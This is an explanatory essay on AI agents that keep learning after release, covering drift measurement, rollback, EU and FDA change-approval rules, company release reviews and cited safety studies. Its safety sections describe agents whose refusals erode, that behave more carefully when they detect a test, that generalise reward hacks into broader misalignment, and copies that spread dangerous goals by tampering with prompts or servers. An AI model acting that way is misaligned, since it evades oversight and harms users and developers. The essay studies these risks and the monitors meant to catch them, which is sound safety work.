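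One possible measure is the KL divergence from the reference on a fixed set of prompts. For small changes, it grows with the square of the distance, so the total depends heavily on whether the updates push in the same direction. If each version has a divergence of 0.0001 from the one before it, a week of 28 updates in unrelated directions adds up to about 0.003. If they all push the same way, as they would under steady pressure from users' reactions, the total is 28² × 0.0001, or about 0.078. A limit on the size of each update would not distinguish between these two weeks.

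An average over all tokens can still hide the change that matters most. Suppose the probability that the agent starts its backup test falls from 95% to 5%. The divergence at that decision is very large, 2.65, but averaged over a session of 100,000 tokens it is only 0.00003. The developer also needs to count specific actions, such as the share of migrations with a tested backup, and compare those counts with the reference. Someone has to choose the actions in advance, so the list will mostly cover dangers that people have already thought of.

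Good lessons count toward a drift limit just as bad ones do. When the model reaches the limit and passes the full tests, the developer can make it the new reference, but replacing the reference every month brings back bio-creep at a slower pace. Simulations by Feng and colleagues suggest keeping the older references too. The current model needs to be compared with them on each type of task, because a model that knows this year's database software may score well overall while doing worse on older systems.

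Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to re-evaluate a general-purpose system after every learning step, particularly when it learns separately for each user. They suggest pausing learning at intervals to measure the system's abilities and tendencies in controlled trials, and building in circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning. For example, a sudden fall in tested backups could trigger a circuit-breaker even if customers were happy.

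### What a rollback can undo

Restoring old weights is simple if the developer has kept them, although OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The greater drawback is that restoring them erases every useful lesson learned since. At four updates a day, a developer who discovers the backup problem after ten days loses 40 updates. Retraining from the old checkpoint on the saved records, without the harmful ones, might recover some of what those updates taught. But the records are now off-policy, and many came from agents that had already stopped testing backups. The developer has to find the affected sessions first, or the model will learn the same habit again.

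Removing only the bad lesson would be better, but nobody knows how to do this reliably in the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Subtracting the bad update's weight change doesn't cleanly remove its effect, because the training program calculated all the later updates from weights that already included it.

An adapter is easier to undo because the developer can switch it off for the customers who use it. But if the developer rolls back the base model and keeps the adapter, the pair may behave in ways that nobody has tested.

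Notes are the easiest updates to correct. Gradient Flow describes memories and revised instructions as comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible, and expects businesses to adopt them well before routine weight updates. But bad advice in a note can spread to other agents. If one agent writes "skip the backup test on small databases", another may copy the advice into a shared store, a third may merge it into a general procedure, and a fourth may turn it into a script. Deleting the original leaves these three versions in place, unless each records its sources so that it can be found and deleted too. Rolling back the weights doesn't change the notes either, so the restored model may still read the bad advice and follow it. A complete rollback needs copies of the weights, adapters, notes and tools from the same moment.

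Restoring an earlier version of the model does not recover a customer's lost database or recall a sent email. On a month-long task, the restored model also takes over a plan that the faulty version made, and it may rely on a backup that nobody has tested. The developer has to find out which projects the faulty version worked on and have a person or a sound model check them. For long tasks, this could take more work than restoring the weights.

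### Laws that approve changes in advance

Regulators have faced a similar difficulty with products that change after approval, and both the European Union and the United States let developers get certain changes approved in advance.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or education. Under *Article 43* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes in a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the assessment must also have covered those changes. Article 15 separately requires providers to reduce the risk that a system that continues to learn will learn from its own biased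 outputs.

A provider can specify its data sources, training procedure, tests and drift limit in advance, but not what customers will teach the system. The Act's text doesn't settle whether specifying the procedure is enough. A plan to recalibrate a hiring tool's scores each month within stated error limits would probably be enough, while "the agent will learn from its work" probably would not. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses substantial modification.

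These duties are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation moved the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, with other high-risk duties following in August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the changes as more cosmetic than real and says that they mainly gave the EU more time. The exemption for planned learning has therefore probably survived unchanged.

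The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed later updates separately. Feng and colleagues describe its 2019 proposal to let manufacturers list the changes they expected and the procedure for testing them, then release updates without further FDA intervention. The proposal did not specify a test procedure, and their simulations show how much the choice of procedure matters. Congress authorized this approach in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

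The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. This suits a program that reads brain scans and will need retraining for a new scanner. The developer of an agent that learns from its customers can't list the changes in advance, because they depend on what the customers teach it.

### Company reviews and frequent updates

Frontier developers mostly set their own release rules for general-purpose models, within broader legal requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Before public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, including automated attacks, and outsiders test the most capable models. OpenAI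 also reviews alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. If the evidence is insufficient, it can stop training or withhold the release.

Reviewing a version before release takes too much work for people to repeat every five hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes assessments of biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, of the models' ability to improve AI itself, and of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's 2025 rules, under which an internal advisory group reads reports on capabilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether to deploy.

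OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already lets the company run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model. For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI updates its full safety report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities. For its most capable models, it considers every six months whether to update the report, and it can skip the update if, for example, capabilities haven't materially changed since the last report. A model released four times a day would go through about 730 versions in six months. Each could differ only slightly from the one before, even if the changes add up to a material difference, so the rule works for a learning model only if OpenAI measures the change since the last full report, as the framework's wording implies.

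OpenAI has meanwhile been moving towards more review during training. After a security incident in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, long enough for 67 five-hour cycles. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Live learning is a run that continues indefinitely, so such a rule would need to specify how often developers must renew the documentation.

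Automated tests and monitoring can run as often as the model is updated, while people review the update procedure in advance and the model itself at fixed intervals or whenever its drift reaches a set limit. This arrangement seems reasonable for something like Tab, where a 1% canary covers four million requests a day and a bad suggestion wastes only a moment. It is a much weaker safeguard for an agent that runs customers' systems, because the worst mistakes are rare and the automated tests may not include them.

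The developer of such an agent can also release updates less often. Moving from four updates a day to one a week gives each release 28 times as much evidence and leaves time for a proper review. For short tasks, the developer loses the fresh, on-policy data that Cursor's five-hour cycle provides. The loss is much smaller for projects that last a week or more, because most of their feedback wouldn't arrive within five hours anyway.

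## Safety when the model in use is no longer the model that was tested

Developers usually do safety training and testing last. Once a model has passed, they freeze its weights, so users get the same model that the testers examined. Government institutes also rely on this when they test a model before release and report on its risks. If the model then learns from deployment, the report may soon describe a version that nobody uses. Release gates and drift limits catch some changes, but only in behaviour that someone has decided to measure.

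### How refusals weaken

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem using an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights from users' reactions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws. After release, some users object to its refusals, mostly security professionals testing systems they are responsible for and developers annoyed by an unnecessary refusal. They are pleased when CodeBot complies after they object, so training makes it comply sooner.

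Suppose 1,000 users object, of whom 990 have a legitimate purpose and ten are attackers. If helping one attacker does as much harm as helping 1,000 legitimate users does good, then helping everyone who objects has a net value of 990 − 10 × 1,000 = −9,010. But the training data show 1,000 satisfied users, because the attackers are satisfied too and their victims never rate the conversation. Attackers may also notice that objecting works, and then they will make up more than 1% of the people who object.

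CodeBot could also become less safe without anyone attacking it. Researchers who discuss flaws for good reasons might inadvertently teach it how to exploit them. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and be more careful during one than in ordinary use. The developer can repeat the tests, but if the test sessions enter the training data, CodeBot may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Keeping those sessions out of the data avoids this but doesn't make testing any cheaper. Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), argues that developers can't afford to run today's evaluations continually or keep repeating the large RL stage that teaches a model to behave well.

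Some safety measures work only if the model learns nothing after they are applied. A developer may remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, from the pre-training text. An agent that learns on the job can acquire this knowledge later, and an attacker could supply it in pieces that each look harmless. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, calls this losing the "last-mover advantage". The post also describes three ways an agent's values might change after release: training on tasks that nobody selected for safety, reflection on its own goals, and the spread of values from other copies of the agent.

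### Tasks that nobody selected for safety

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but it doesn't choose the tasks customers bring later, and some of those will reward it. The post compares this with human jobs: people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. It also cites OpenClaw-RL, in which an agent learned to help a simulated student hand in homework that didn't look machine-written. The comparison is plausible, but the OpenClaw-RL experiment measured how fast the agent learned the student's wishes, not whether it became less honest elsewhere.

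There is better evidence that even harmless training can weaken refusals. Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets can damage a model's safety training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in models that invent their own practice tasks. One of these, Absolute-Zero, alternates between writing coding problems and solving them. Its share of safe responses to harmful requests gradually fell over 200 training steps. SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on its recent failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

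These systems' weights changed through their own attempts, without a person choosing the data, as they would in learning from deployment. But the systems practised on exercises instead of customers' work. The model that received the extra safety training also started as a base model, without the usual safety training, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a finished product would stay safe.

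Agents can also become less cautious without any change to their weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model write down strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. With these notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It tried the remaining quarter but failed. When the researchers told it to treat the notes as reference material and make its own decisions, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

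Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models that stored lessons from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. To rule out longer prompts as the cause, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful browser tasks that five of the models carried out.

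| Model | No stored lessons | With stored lessons | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The lessons describe how to get things done, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that they make an agent more inclined to act when it should refuse. Retrieving more lessons at once made the effect stronger, and the effect was still present after 800 steps. But part of the increase reflects competence. In 39% of the household cases where Claude became unsafe, the lesson mainly corrected the format of its output, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously failed to complete.

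This experiment is the closest of these to what commercial agents do in 2026, since many of them already keep notes on their work. But the websites and homes were simulated, and real users also send harmful requests. When the researchers added the agent's own refusals of such requests to its memory, it became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks, so a developer would have to choose how much useful work to give up for safety.

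Bad habits may cause problems beyond excessive willingness to act. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL also became misaligned in situations unrelated to coding. That training took place before release, in environments Anthropic controlled, but Composer learned two reward hacks from live use. A developer who finds such a hack therefore has reason to check the model's behaviour on other tasks as well as repair the reward.

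### Reflection that revises goals

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean coming to treat one's existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, some people start with ordinary moral views and become utilitarians, who care mainly about total welfare. This change can lead them to take animal welfare more seriously, but an extreme version of utilitarianism could justify killing people to end their suffering.

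Suppose an agent has instructions to be helpful and honest, and a customer asks for a progress report that hides a delay. The agent must decide which instruction matters more. Without a memory, it loses its conclusion when the session ends. If it saves a note that customers' wishes come first, it will apply that rule to later customers, and training the model on its work could make the rule part of the weights.

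*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that several things will prompt this kind of reflection. Agents will meet situations where nobody has worked out what people want. They may also change their view of the world in ways that affect their values. This happened to the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose account of personal identity led him to think it incoherent to care greatly about his own future and not about other people's. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful thought.

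The post supports this almost entirely by argument. It cites no experiment in which an agent's values changed like this, and it acknowledges that several other researchers disagree. An agent can question whether a backup test is worth 40 minutes without questioning whether it should serve the customer at all. Good safety training might also give it values that survive reflection.

One set of experiments suggests that reasoning sometimes keeps an agent from drifting from its assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated hedge fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. After 15 steps, they reversed the goal in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while the version with it mostly switched to the new one. But working out which instruction applies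 is easier and safer than asking whether the instruction is right, and none of the runs lasted long enough for an agent to develop its own conclusions.

### Spread between copies

Copies of a model that share a memory store or receive the same weight updates can pass on values as well as skills. Alex Mallen, whom the post cites, argues that the values most likely to spread are those that involve gaining long-term influence, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. He thinks most such values are dangerous. An agent whose lessons are all in text files could copy those files and start new agents with them, without stealing any weights.

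The known cases are much milder and mostly depended on people or the public internet. Some chatbots have adopted "spiral personas" and persuaded users to share prompts that bring out the same persona in other chats. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* also cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. These cases show that an odd character trait can spread after release, but not that a model planned to spread it.

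Redwood Research is more worried about a dangerous goal that arises only rarely, perhaps when an agent gets an unusually ambitious task with real resources. If this happens in one task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a product that handles a million tasks a day will produce about ten cases daily. One affected copy might influence others through a shared codebase or memory files, or by tampering with prompts or the servers that run the model. The model wouldn't have needed to deceive the testers, because it didn't have the goal during the tests. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer's aims, but thought it unlikely with the models of spring 2026 because they were too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and stealth.

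Menon and colleagues tested a simple form of spread, in which one agent takes over another's unfinished work. The hedge fund's agent had to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders urged it to protect the environment. The researchers measured drift as

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T,

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. If the fund invests everything, D is simply the share in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted during a 30-step run, while the newer models stayed at or near zero. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini for ten steps, with its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even more money into the wrong stocks. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return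 to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

The drift was less like a change of values than the word "inherited" suggests. In a related test, many models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old holdings, which may be inertia or a misreading of the instructions. A more explicit prompt about using the whole budget removed nearly all of GPT-5-mini's drift. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered after taking over, and only Qwen3-235B showed much lasting drift. Nothing persisted beyond the context, so the experiment involved no learning between sessions.

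The arrangement is still realistic for long tasks, where a new or restored version of a model takes over its predecessor's plan and records.

When Redwood Research reviewed companies' published assessments in mid-May 2026, it found little about such risks. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 and xAI's on Grok 4.1 contained no substantive analysis of losing control of the model. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave more relevant evidence, for instance about monitoring, but didn't analyse that risk either. Meta's report on Muse Spark analysed loss of control but didn't mention that goals could spread after release. Only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed such spread, arguing that Mythos wasn't careful or strategic enough to spread a goal unnoticed. Redwood largely agreed.

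Redwood mainly criticized Anthropic for then ignoring the subject in its overall conclusions and assuming that the model's motives at release would last. Redwood also expected that the argument from incompetence would soon fail as models improved, and that the absence of earlier incidents would be weak evidence about a more capable successor. In November, OpenAI described its review of alerts from internal use. This review could expose a goal as it spreads, but it doesn't replace assessing how stable the model's motives are.

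### Testing many possible histories

When a model keeps learning after release, a test of the released version covers only its starting point. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing what the model could become by running many copies through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and others with attackers, and measuring each copy's abilities and tendencies along the way. Evaluators would use the results to estimate how many ordinary histories end badly and how easily an attacker can make a well-behaved copy behave badly.

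A second model, a predictive monitor, would be trained on the same records. It would use a deployed agent's current state and upcoming work to forecast the agent's later behaviour, with an estimate of the forecast's certainty. For CodeBot, it might predict that another month of work for security firms would bring the refusal rate below an agreed limit. The developer could then intervene before that happened, whereas an output filter reacts only after CodeBot has produced something harmful.

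Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles, both familiar from the study of dynamical systems such as the weather. One is sensitivity to small differences. If two nearly identical copies grow apart at a rate λ, an initial difference d₀ reaches a size d after

t = ln(d / d₀) / λ.

If two copies of CodeBot differ by 0.1 percentage points in how often they refuse, and the difference doubles every week, it will reach 10 points in 6.6 weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would keep a forecast useful for only 3.3 more weeks.

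Shao and colleagues saw a sudden change of this kind in a simulated customer-service agent with a memory. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The result shows that one customer can affect an agent's behaviour more than the previous fifty. But this was a single run with ten test questions at each check, so it doesn't establish that the agent was chaotic in the mathematical sense.

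The other obstacle is that a system may have several end states, and tests may never reach some of them. Something similar happened with Kongsilp's simulated shopping agents, most of which collapsed if they learned from a failure on the first night. An evaluator who saw only the successful runs would have had no reason to suspect the collapse. If 1% of histories lead to a bad end state, 100 simulated histories have a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. If 100,000 customers each had their own copy, about 1,000 copies would reach that state.

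Test runs can reveal such an end state, but no number of good runs can rule one out, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. With a "contractive" update rule, for example, two copies that receive the same experience become more alike. If each week's updates removed 10% of the difference between them, about a tenth would remain after 22 weeks. The drawback is that an agent forgets what it learned earlier at a similar rate unless later work repeats it, which is a problem if the agent is supposed to remember its customer's habits.

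For long tasks, the proposal also brings back the long simulations that learning on the job was meant to avoid. Three hundred histories of six months each add up to 150 years of simulated work, with simulated customers who have to react realistically throughout. Evaluators could skip waiting time and reuse the histories for similar agents, but they would still need a good simulator of the work, and if one existed, the developer could have used it for training. The method looks more practical for CodeBot, which has many short conversations, than for an agent that runs a business.

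### Safety benefits of continued learning

Learning after release can also make an agent safer. A developer who discovers a new kind of failure can train the agent to handle it within days, without waiting for the next model or adding another rule to the system prompt. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could add a little character training, which teaches a model the values and manner its developer wants, before each update. In a loop like Composer's, this could happen several times a day. It might keep refusals from eroding, which should be easier than restoring them. The Absolute-Zero model's weak recovery came from a single round of safety training at the end, so it doesn't show whether regular training would work.

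An agent with a detailed memory may also explain its actions better, provided it is honest. If its notes are readable, a person or another model can inspect everything it has chosen to keep. A filter can block a dangerous lesson as the agent writes it down, even if the conversation that produced it looked innocent. If a monitor finds a note that customers' wishes outrank honesty, someone can delete it before the agent applies the rule again.

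In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents became less safe even though every note they stored came from a harmless task. A reviewer who read the notes one at a time would probably have found nothing to delete, so the developer also has to test how the agent behaves with all its notes in place. Readability still helps with the repair, since the developer can have the agent retrieve fewer notes, or remove them and start again.

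Changes in the weights are harder to inspect. Chan suggests classifiers that read a model's internal activity and need little compute, and tests of whether its behaviour stays consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. CodeBot, for example, should treat a request for an exploit the same way in formal or casual wording. Such a test could expose a model that is careful only when it detects signs of a test, but not one whose refusals have weakened equally everywhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that researchers will learn to identify the parts of a network that produce refusals. A program could then check after every update whether, say, 50 such features had survived, and might detect damage before it affected behaviour. This is still a research aim, because current methods for finding these features assume a fixed model.

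### Choosing not to use continual learning

Some developers might decide that the benefits of continual learning don't justify the risk. In a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei said that fixed weights had made alignment easier, because the many copies of a model are in effect the same agent. He said that continual learning would bring new alignment problems and may not be necessary, so doing without it is perhaps one way to make AI systems safe. He was sceptical about international treaties on AI in general, but thought an agreement to avoid one particular path "doesn't seem dead on arrival".

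Keeping the weights fixed between tested releases is most attractive if notes and long contexts are enough for most jobs, as Amodei believes, because companies would then lose little by doing so. They would lose much more if weight updates turned out to be essential for valuable work. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an AI could not invent whole new fields, and then further fields based on those, through its context alone. He doubts that language models can do this at all.

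Competition could also undermine the choice. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the public agents whose weights can change without limit and in ways nobody can read, but expects developers of open models to release such agents once the technique is widespread. If those agents were much more capable, other companies would be tempted to follow. Companies might also use such agents internally and sell only fixed, tested snapshots. The risk of spread would then be concentrated inside the company, where agents may have access to the code and servers that run other copies.

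An agreement would need to define precisely what it forbids, because retraining on users' sessions every six months is normal practice and retraining every five hours uses much the same steps. A rule could set a minimum interval between updates, or require a full set of safety tests before each one. It would also have to cover memory. Amodei's argument concerns weights, but the agents that lost much of their caution after ordinary bug fixing or web browsing had fixed weights. Without weight updates, an agent would be easier to inspect and restore, but its developer would still have to test it together with the notes it had collected.
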